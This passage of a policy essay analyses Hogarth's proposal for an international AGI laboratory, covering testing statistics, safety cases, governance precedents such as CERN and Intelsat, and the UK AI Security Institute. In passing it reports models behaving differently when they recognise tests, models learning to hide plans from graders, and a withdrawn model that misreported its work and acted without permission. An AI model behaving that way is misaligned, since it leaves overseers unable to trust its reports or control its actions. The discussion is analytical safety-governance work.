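If one trial failed, it would take about 4.7 million trials, rather than 3 million, to show a failure rate below one in a million. Even a test with no failures might not be good enough. If customers used the system 10 million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean ten failures every day. That rate would be excellent for wrong answers about train times but intolerable for attacks on a power grid.

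Testing safeguards separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If a harmful act has to get past two independent safeguards, and each misses one case in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million. Testers could check each safeguard with 3,000 trials. But a clever system might find one trick that beats both, in which case the safeguards aren't independent and the one-in-a-million figure doesn't hold.

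The trials have to be independent too. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board were closer to one trial than to 1,200.

A worse problem is that the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3 million clean trials, only the other 30,000 are evidence of how it would behave outside, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Testers would not know which trials those were, or that the rest were useless. OpenAI suggests that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a good idea, but it would fail if a model could hide that it recognised a test.

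### Safety cases

A safety case combines tests with other evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that explains, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. For the Island, the main claim might be that customers cannot use the system to make a biological weapon. The reasons given might be that the system refuses such requests and that a monitor catches those it fails to refuse, with test results for each.

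The context of a safety case matters as much as its evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also tie the argument to a given context. A safety case for running a system behind an air gap, with trained staff reading its answers, would be almost no help in deciding whether to sell the system to a bank.

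AISI, which declines to certify any model as safe, published templates for safety cases in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*. Under its template for cyberattacks, if tests show that a model cannot carry out an attack, nobody has to work out whether it would attempt one. This is the easiest kind of case to make, but it is useless for a God-like system, which by definition could do a great deal of damage. The Island would have to show that the system would not do harm, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried.

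The companies are still some way from producing safety cases like that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

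According to the Indian Express, the guidelines include manual checks of training data, records that nobody can alter afterwards, and a monitor that automatically pauses a run when it detects a dangerous action. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans. The guidelines cover only training, not the decision to release a model, which is what Hogarth's test is about.

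### The decision to release

OpenAI's release standard is much weaker than proof. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. The framework specifies who decides whether the risks are low enough, which neither Hogarth nor the MAGIC paper does, but the people who decide also want to sell the model.

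AI companies do sometimes decide against releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

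OpenAI applied something like MAGIC's stop rule here, despite having strong competitors. But the decision was fairly easy because the tests found a clear problem and the company already had a better-behaved model on sale. The Island would face its hardest decision when a system had passed every test and its members had waited ten years for a product.

Clean tests inside the facility might also miss what happens among millions of users. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of a model's abilities show up only after a million people have used it. They use this as an argument against today's models, but it also applies to their own facility. If one user in a million would discover a dangerous ability, 1,000 testers would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT's model for months, and users still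 found ways around its precautions within a day.

The Island could use other AI systems to simulate millions of users. This would provide enough users but not the full variety of real use, because simulated users mostly try things that resemble what people have tried before. Their environment would also be simulated, while real users would connect the system to their own software, their bank accounts and other AIs.

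Drug regulators deal with the same difficulty by monitoring drugs after approval. The final trials before approval often include no more than 3,000 people, so by the rule of three they can rule out only side effects more common than about one in 1,000. Regulators rely on reports from doctors to find rarer ones and can withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI likewise releases models from research in stages, first to its own staff and then to customers, with a safety review before each stage.

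The Island would probably need a similar series of small releases, perhaps starting with a few hospitals or universities in member states. Hogarth's rule would not allow this, because each release would put an unproven system off-island to collect evidence that it was safe. The releases would also work only if the facility could end them. It could not recall copies of the weights, so it would have to keep the system on computers it controlled and give users access over a network. That would mean giving up the air gap for every model it tested this way.

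## Who would own and join the facility, and whether they would agree

Hogarth modeled a publicly owned Island on CERN. In his essay, he cited CERN to show that governments can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research.

CERN has been a success, but it is weak evidence that governments would agree to the Island. According to CERN's account of its convention, European governments founded it in 1954 to revive fundamental research after the Second World War. No company was trying to make money from particle collisions, so there was no profit motive to remove. The members also gave up nothing that they would otherwise have used against each other.

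### What CERN's members agreed to

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to pure research, bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results. In 2025 its four largest experiments submitted 253 papers, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). If the Island published its methods at that rate, it would show outsiders how to break the ban.

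The convention does not give CERN a monopoly. Its laboratories have to cooperate with national ones and avoid duplicating their work. Until 2009, American physicists had a more powerful collider near Chicago, which nobody considered illegal.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, keep control of their technology by concentrating expensive equipment in one place. This works for CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel but not for AI chips, which a rich company can order by the thousand, so the Island would need a law to keep control of its technology.

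Another clause in CERN's rules lets a member withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. This rarely matters in particle physics, but the same clause in an AI treaty would cause trouble at the Island, because it would let a government withhold whatever it had learned about building God-like systems.

CERN is small. Its 25 member states, which do not include the United States or China, together contribute 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Contributions are scaled to national income, so Germany pays 20.4% of the total and Estonia 0.17%. The laboratory employs fewer than 3,000 staff, although more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines.

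Each CERN member has one vote, and the most important decisions need two-thirds of all members, currently 17. The 17 smallest contributors pay less than 23% of the budget, so they could outvote the eight countries that pay the other 77%. To guard against this, some recommendations of CERN's Finance Committee need the support of countries that pay at least 51% of contributions. Germany accepts this arrangement while contributing about 250 million francs a year, but I doubt that the United States would accept it for a technology that might determine who runs the world.

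ITER is a better precedent for getting rivals to share a facility. The United States, China and Russia all belong to it, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. They signed the agreement in 2006 and planned to switch the reactor on in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034. Each partner wanted to build some of the parts, which then had to fit together. A delay like this on the Island would be tolerable, or even welcome, if the ban held, but if it didn't, somebody else could finish first.

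### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a system for nuclear energy that was much closer to the Island. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of nuclear work. Individual countries could still carry out safe activities, such as running small research reactors.

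The advisers, who included Oppenheimer, did not think inspectors would be enough. If countries could lawfully run dangerous plants, an inspector would have to work out what each plant was for, whereas if only the authority could run them, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation. The advisers also thought able scientists would not want to spend their lives as policemen, so the authority had to do the most interesting research itself. Both arguments apply to the Island.

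However, they wanted the authority to spread its plants over many countries rather than use a single site, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no decisive lead over the others. Hogarth's proposal lacks this protection, because whoever seized its one facility would control the whole project.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks before discussing controls.

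The dispute was mostly about the order of steps, with each government asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreigners and stopped its own programme. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would give up their bombs first and hope for inspections later. The US Navy also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations, which did not help. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

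An Island treaty would face the same problem of who acts first. American companies are ahead, so the United States would have to hand over their best models and engineers in return for a Chinese promise to stop trying to build superintelligence itself. China would have to stop while it was behind, before it knew whether the facility would treat it fairly.

There are two reasons to be a bit more hopeful than the history of 1946 suggests. MAGIC would start with models no better than ones anyone can now download, so neither side would have to reveal anything valuable in the first years of joint work. A God-like system might also threaten the country that owned it, which an atomic bomb did not. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues for an agreement on the grounds that governments leading the race could lose control of their own military systems, which is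 in no nation's interest. This argument works only on leaders who think that losing control is likely, since a president who expects his country's AI to obey has the same reason to race as Stalin had.

### Who gets in

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that every member enforce the ban but that only a small international team work on the most advanced systems. A few powerful states could start the project if they made early, believable promises that others could join.

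The team would be chosen on four criteria: expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks, and international representation as far as possible. Representation conflicts with expertise, because most of the world's leading AI researchers work for a few companies in the United States, Britain and China. A team chosen for expertise would leave out most of Africa and Latin America. The conflict-of-interest rule would also be hard to apply, because almost everyone with experience of building frontier models owns shares in a company that builds them.

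Hausenloy and colleagues think that a country that joined the project, even without being able to enter it, would gain safety, a share of the benefits and some influence over a technology that American companies now develop behind closed doors. This is a reasonable bargain for a poor country, which was not going to build God-like AI anyway and so would give up very little by accepting the ban. For the same reason, its signature would add little to the ban, except that it could no longer host somebody else's data centre. The signatures that matter most are those of the countries that might otherwise build such AI, and these countries would give up the most by signing.

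Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and China claims it as a province. A treaty open only to states would exclude the place it most needed to control. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a month after China. An AI treaty could admit Taiwan in the same way if China agreed to it again.

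MAGIC's first benefits would be easy to share. They would be discoveries like those of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and giving one more country the formula for a drug costs almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose systems would be harder to divide, and Hausenloy and colleagues say only that members should share them equitably.

That word could mean several things. Suppose that the facility earned $1 trillion a year.

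| Rule for dividing $1 trillion | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares for 193 states | $5.2 billion each: about $430,000 per person in Nauru, under $4 in India |
| Equal shares for every person | About $120 each |
| By money invested | Most of it to the few states that paid for the facility |

Each of these rules has supporters who would call it equitable. Countries would probably spend longer negotiating which one to use than negotiating the rest of the treaty, and they would have to choose before they knew whether there would be any profits.

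Hausenloy and colleagues cite two treaties as evidence that countries can manage this kind of agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a fairly good example because every country ratified it. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas God-like AI is attractive because nothing else could do what it does. The other example, the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, is a poor one. TRIPS obliged many developing countries to grant patents on medicines that their companies had been free to copy. Those countries then had to fight for a 2001 declaration confirming their right to override the patents in a health emergency.

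### The Intelsat alternative

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a commercial model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to own the world's communications satellites. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits, free access to the technology, and contracts for their own companies where price and quality were competitive.

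The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first, because votes followed use of the system and Americans made the most international calls. The rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including the budget, this dropped to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

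Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* applies the model to AI. The United States would get 52% of the votes, in line with its share of the equity.

| Design | How members get votes | Largest member | Important decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | One each | 4% of votes, 20% of contributions | Two-thirds of members |
| Intelsat, 1964 | By use of the system | US, 60.1% | US plus 12.5% |
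| Intelsat, 1973 | By use, with one vote each in an assembly | US, capped at 40% | Divided among three bodies |
| Forethought's plan | By equity | US, 52% | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
| MAGIC | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win every ordinary vote alone. To reach two-thirds, it would need about 31% of the votes held by other countries (14.7 of 48 points). Intelsat's 1964 rule required almost the same share (12.5 of 39.9 points). The other members could never pass anything against American wishes. Their main protection is the second condition, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, because the United States could not meet it by making a deal with one or two large investors.

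Forethought openly defends this imbalance. In its introduction to the series, it argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries a say in a small number of decisions, while the Americans run the project day to day. This makes the plan easier to sell in Washington and probably faster, but unattractive to China, which would be joining a company that its main rival controlled.

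Intelsat is better evidence than CERN in some ways. It handled a technology that was both commercial and strategic, and it started quickly. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, the members signed two years later, and the satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. One reason for the speed was that the first agreements were temporary. The Europeans accepted American control because they could renegotiate later, and in 1973 they got the American vote down to 40%. The United States also kept the talks away from the UN, where it feared the Soviet Union would stall them.

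But Intelsat did not need the Soviet Union, which launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small and harmed no one, whereas even a small rival would defeat the Island's purpose. Forethought thinks a group limited to the United States and its close intelligence partners would be far easier to negotiate, but notes that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Hogarth's ban needs a group that includes China, and Intelsat is a precedent only for a group without the main rival.

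Intelsat also lost its monopoly gradually. It began to face competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, then from regional ones, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. The monopoly ended without any dramatic breach of the treaty, because the technology had become cheap enough that governments no longer saw a reason to have a single supplier. Better algorithms could end an AI monopoly in the same way, by making AI cheaper to build.

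### What would happen to the companies

Hogarth wanted a "practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation". He also urged the companies to coordinate or merge on their own. He thought many of the people running them would welcome government intervention, because they privately admitted having no way to slow down together.

Hogarth gave little detail about how the transformation would work. A government could buy the companies, take them over by law, or ban their main business and hire the staff who lost their jobs. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That is around 900 years of CERN contributions at $1.25 to the franc. Much of this value comes from the hope that OpenAI will build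 something like God-like AI. If a government banned that business before buying the company, the price would be much lower, and shareholders would go to court.

Hogarth based his case for a voluntary merger on OpenAI's 2018 charter, which he described as expressing a willingness to "merge and assist". The charter does not use the word "merge". It commits OpenAI only to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is close to building AGI first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival met these conditions, and companies rarely conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and more responsible.

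In November 2023, seven months after the essay, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about replacing him and merging the two companies. Press reports at the time said Amodei turned down both offers. Altman returned within days. If two laboratories whose founders had once worked together could not merge under those conditions, a merger of five or six seems very unlikely without a law. Competition authorities, whose job is to prevent mergers of all the leading firms, would also have to allow it.

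OpenAI has since moved further from the CERN model. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The original non-profit kept a stake of about a quarter.

Hogarth's account of the founders' motives partly explains why the founders don't merge their companies. He thought they sincerely expected great benefits, had persuaded themselves that the outcome would be better if they were in control, and wanted a place in history. A laboratory with 25 owners could bring those benefits, but it would frustrate the founders' wish for control and a place in history.

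The Intelsat model would avoid the problem by leaving the companies alone. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to manage the system and represent the United States, and COMSAT hired other firms to build the satellites. Forethought would likewise have its AI project hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and pay for much larger training runs than they could afford. This is much more practical than turning OpenAI into something like a physics laboratory, but it brings back the profit motive that Hogarth wanted to remove, because a contractor with a monopoly on building God-like AI could become the most valuable company in history.

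### The cost

In 2023 Hogarth was alarmed that at least eight organisations working on AGI had raised $20 billion between them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). That is more per day than CERN's members pay in a year. Hogarth's figure is money raised and the later one is planned spending, but the scale has obviously changed.

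The Island need not cost $725 billion, because much of the companies' spending goes on serving customers and on ordinary cloud computing. At the price given earlier, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, or roughly two years of CERN contributions, and a million would cost $31 billion. Several governments could afford even the larger sum. If no one else was allowed to compete, the facility also would not have to buy new chips every year.

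The $725 billion investment in data centres makes a ban politically difficult. Investors have paid for them on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and so have the pension funds and local governments that depend on them. A ban in April 2023 would have disappointed a few start-ups, but by late 2026 it would threaten a large part of the American stock market. Scher and colleagues would still let the owners use the chips to run existing models, but the owners paid for them expecting to run better ones.

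### China and the politics of 2026

Some American and European researchers told Hogarth that they had to stay ahead because China might build AGI first. He was sceptical because the Chinese Communist Party has a history of controlling companies in the name of stability, and he thought the party was unlikely to let one build a system "more powerful than Xi Jinping".

The Party has kept control of how people use AI. New rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some of their custom agents in response, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). But the Party has not stopped companies from building more capable models or from giving them away. In September 2026, the three best openly available models in a comparison cited by Xiaomi were all Chinese,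 scoring 44 to 46, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The best American model then scored 58 on the same index. None of these systems is God-like, so Hogarth may still be right about what Beijing would do at the last step, but an American president is unlikely to rely on that.

The United States and China have at least been talking. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, though the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement called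 it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

An incident channel is worth having, and any larger agreement may have to begin with one. But it requires very little of either side. After the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, they kept building missiles for another two decades.

The day after the dialogue was announced, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The Island would restrict AI development everywhere outside it, so this position rules it out for as long as he holds it. He has changed his mind on other subjects, but a treaty that depends on him changing it on this one is a weak plan.

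The companies moved further than the White House did. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast to go, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

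Amodei wants several companies to go on building the most advanced AI at a safer speed, with inspectors watching. This fits Hogarth's belief that the leaders of the laboratories would rather not race. It fits the Island proposal much less well, because Hogarth wanted the companies to stop and let one public laboratory do the work.

At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Auditing companies that build their own systems is close to the approach that Hausenloy and colleagues rejected in 2023 because it might catch a dangerous system too late.

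Hogarth expected that it would take "a major misuse event" to wake up the public and governments. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild test of this. It led to a lot of activity in a short time, but nobody in power proposed a ban or a shared laboratory. Nobody had died, though, so the attack is little guide to what governments would do after a catastrophe. They might sign almost any treaty, even a badly designed one, which is a decent reason to work out the details of a good one beforehand.

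### The price of waiting

A monopoly laboratory would probably deliver the benefits of advanced AI, such as medical treatments, later than competing companies would. Hogarth wrote that his younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment. He understood why people wanted to believe in God-like AI, but thought the risks of building it without proper governance were too high.

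The disagreement depends on how many people would die because of the delay and how much the Island would cut the risk of human extinction. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If God-like AI would certainly cure it, and the Island delayed the cure by ten years, up to 100 million people would die in the meantime. That is about 1.2% of the 8.2 billion people alive, so by this rough calculation the Island would be worth the wait if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If the AI would cure everything, the delay might lead to 600 million deaths, and the Island would have to cut the risk by about 7 points.

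Either figure is easy to meet for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and thinks the Island would work, but impossible for someone who puts the risk at 1%. The calculation favours hurrying because it leaves out future generations and assumes that the cure depends on God-like AI. The Island's rules would not have restricted AlphaFold, which is a narrow system. If narrow systems can produce most of the medical benefits, waiting would lead to far fewer than 100 million deaths.

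### Who controls the owners

The only institution legally allowed to build God-like AI might become the most powerful on Earth. Hogarth objected to a small group of companies making decisions for everyone, but a small group of officials at the facility could do the same. A column carried by Today in the Markets welcomed his idea because an international agency would end the dangerous race between private companies. If the agency worked, it would end that race, but there would then be a struggle to control the agency.

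The usual reply is that somebody will have this power anyway, and that many owners are safer than one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes this one of its main arguments for an international project. On this view, most of the gain comes from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A monopoly without such limits could easily be worse than a race, because no rival would be left to resist whoever took control of it.

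Forethought's plan has three physical safeguards. The data centres would be in several member countries, with half the capacity in the United States. The leaders of all the founding members could use a kill switch to shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part, so that no one could easily take the system.

The dispersed data centres resemble the nuclear plants of 1946 and are an improvement on a single island. Dividing the weights would help less, because the parts have to be together in a data centre in some country whenever the model runs. If half the capacity is in the United States, an American government could send soldiers to the buildings and try to disable the switches before the other founders could use them. Those founders would have minutes to act, and would have to be willing to switch off a system their economies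 might by then depend on.

Weighted voting also protects minority members only as long as the majority needs them. Intelsat's partners had ground stations and customers that the Americans wanted. Forethought notes that the United States now depends on allies for much of the chip supply chain, which gives Taiwan and the Netherlands more leverage than Europe had in 1964. But that leverage could disappear once the facility had enough chips, or once a superintelligent system could design a way around the bottleneck. The treaty would then depend on the good faith of whoever controlled the system. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive advantage.

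### Whether anyone should build it at all

Some people who agree with Hogarth about the danger think his facility is the wrong answer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement makes no exception for a public laboratory, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

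Hogarth's essay contains a version of this objection. He quoted the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who told AI developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose: "Don't attempt to build a God." He approved of the remark and said it matched what many alignment researchers had been arguing. A few paragraphs later, he proposed an isolated facility where experts would try to build superintelligence, the kind of system Gebru had warned against.

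The best defence of the Island is that an indefinite ban is hard to keep. Every signatory would know that the first country to break it might gain an enormous advantage, and none could expect to get the benefits lawfully. A shared facility would give them that prospect. It would also give the scientists whose agreement the statement requires a place to find out whether superintelligence can be made safe, which they can't settle by thinking alone.

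The objection to that defence is that the people running a laboratory with a building, a budget and several thousand staff will want it to succeed. Its directors would have to tell their governments, perhaps for decades, that the machine they were hired to build was still too dangerous to switch on. MAGIC's version would at least require them to stop when a safety proof fails, but Hogarth's would not, and a member state that had paid billions while its rivals were legally forbidden to compete would be impatient for results. If governments want both the ban and the research, they could begin with an institute that can study alignment on existing models but not train larger ones. They would then have to reopen the treaty publicly before it could train them.

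## How far the idea shaped the UK AI Safety Institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, tests companies' most advanced models and studies their risks, but does not build frontier models of its own. Hogarth has chaired it from the start and the dates fit, but there is little other evidence that AISI is a modest version of the Island.

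### From the essay to the institute

Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy. The Financial Times published Hogarth's essay on 13 April, so the essay did not inspire the taskforce. Later that month the government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce.

On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning the conversation from economic opportunities to risks, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release. Sunak announced the deal at a London technology conference on 12 June. Six days later, the government named Hogarth the taskforce's unpaid chair.

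By September 2023, Hogarth's taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, as the first AI Safety Summit ended at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth still its chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its director is Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, and its vice-chair is Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a transcript of a House of Commons hearing, the senior official Emran Mian says that the first £100 million was for two financial years, an average of £50 million a year. The annual budget has since grown by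 about a third, before adjusting for inflation. CERN's members pay well over ten times as much as the institute gets now.

### What the essay probably changed

The essay might have helped Hogarth get the job, turned the government's attention to extreme risks, or been the basis for AISI's design. The evidence is strongest for its role in his appointment and weakest for its role in the design.

When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, it cited his work on the State of AI report, his business experience and his industry connections. It did not mention the essay, but that proves little about whether the essay influenced the choice, because a government that wanted AI companies to cooperate would be unlikely to draw attention to its new chair's suggestion that part of their work be made illegal.

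TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) calls the essay "viral" and notes that the appointment came two months later, but does not claim that the essay led to it. The essay probably helped, since it made Hogarth much better known just as the government needed a chair. But he was already a strong candidate, because he had followed AI closely for years and knew many of the people building it. None of the officials involved has publicly explained why they chose him.

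The government's new interest in extreme risks is harder to credit to the essay. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that by October 2023 Sunak was pressing other countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". When AISI opened in November, its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

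A more likely cause is the one-sentence statement that hundreds of scientists and executives published on 30 May, between the essay and the summit, comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects that statement with the "state of panic" among policymakers in June. TIME's sources also remembered the statement, not Hogarth's essay. According to TIME, Sunak had asked the three chief executives at Downing Street why they had signed it. That meeting took place six days before the statement came out, so either he had heard about it in advance or the sources had merged two conversations.

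Matt Clifford, an investor who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, gave MPs another reason for the timing. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million to train GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. No one, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do. Hogarth had made a similar argument about computing power in April, but Clifford could have got it from any of the laboratories.

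The essay was one of several warnings about AI that spring, and probably not the most influential. Sunak could dismiss a newspaper article by an investor more easily than a warning signed by the people building the technology.

After taking office, Hogarth told TIME in 2023 that the taskforce would put near-term risks ahead of more distant ones. The near-term risks included coding tools that help with cyberattacks and models that make dangerous pathogens easier to design. This was a reasonable choice for a new team with a summit a few months away, because testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws but have no test for whether the next model will be superintelligent.

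### No sign of the Island in the design

Hogarth described the taskforce to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said its core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant having enough experts inside government to understand and check the technology. He recalled being told to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and to build a research team quickly. He did not mention a shared international laboratory or a ban on private work in that session.

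Mian gave MPs three reasons for creating AISI: companies might rush their testing to get products to market, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of testing was new enough to need public money. He did not mention the Island either, and neither did Clifford when he described the government's agreements with the companies.

None of these first-hand explanations links AISI to the Island. Sunak's advisers may have discussed the proposal privately, but no public evidence shows that it shaped the institute.

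Ministers based the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce rather than the Island. The Vaccine Taskforce was a small unit that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines and had unusual freedom to make decisions. That explains the AI taskforce's direct line to the prime minister, outside chair and fast hiring. The same model would suit the Island poorly, because the Island was meant to be an air-gapped laboratory that worked slowly for decades.

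Hogarth did repeat one idea from the essay in his evidence to the Lords, saying that society does not allow "open gain-of-function research" and confines such work to biosafety laboratories. He had used this comparison in April to introduce the Island, but in September he used it only to question how freely companies should publish their models. He also told the committee that closed models had serious problems, including secrecy and weak competition.

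### Sentinel

Others in British politics were also thinking about CERN. On 13 June 2023, five days before Hogarth's appointment, former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national AI laboratory called Sentinel. Their report said it would "loosely resemble a version of Cern for AI", according to Times Higher Education.

Sentinel would work with private companies to test AI and learn how to control it. Within five years, it would become the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Blair and Hague also wanted to reduce Britain's dependence on American-owned DeepMind, which had been spending about £1 billion a year. They argued that a laboratory too small to matter globally was not worth funding.

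To make room for it, they proposed winding down the functions of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, because they thought it had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. The institute's director called their comments about it "ill-informed". The institute survived, and the government told AISI to work closely with it.

AISI resembles Blair and Hague's Sentinel much more than the Island, because it is a national body that tests models, works with companies and has freedom to recruit experts. The resemblance does not show that Sunak copied them, since their report came out after the taskforce was funded and recommended strengthening it. Their proposal does make the CERN comparison weaker evidence of Hogarth's influence, because even if an official had called AISI a "CERN for AI" in the summer of 2023, he could easily have got the phrase from Blair and Hague.

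### What AISI does instead

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), rules out most of the powers that Hogarth's facility would have had.

| | The Island | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main work | Building God-like AI | Testing companies' models and researching their risks |
| Other developers | Illegal | Free to continue |
| Owner | An intergovernmental organisation | The British government |
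| Access to models | It builds its own | Companies grant it voluntarily |
| Power over release | Nothing leaves until "provably safe" | None |
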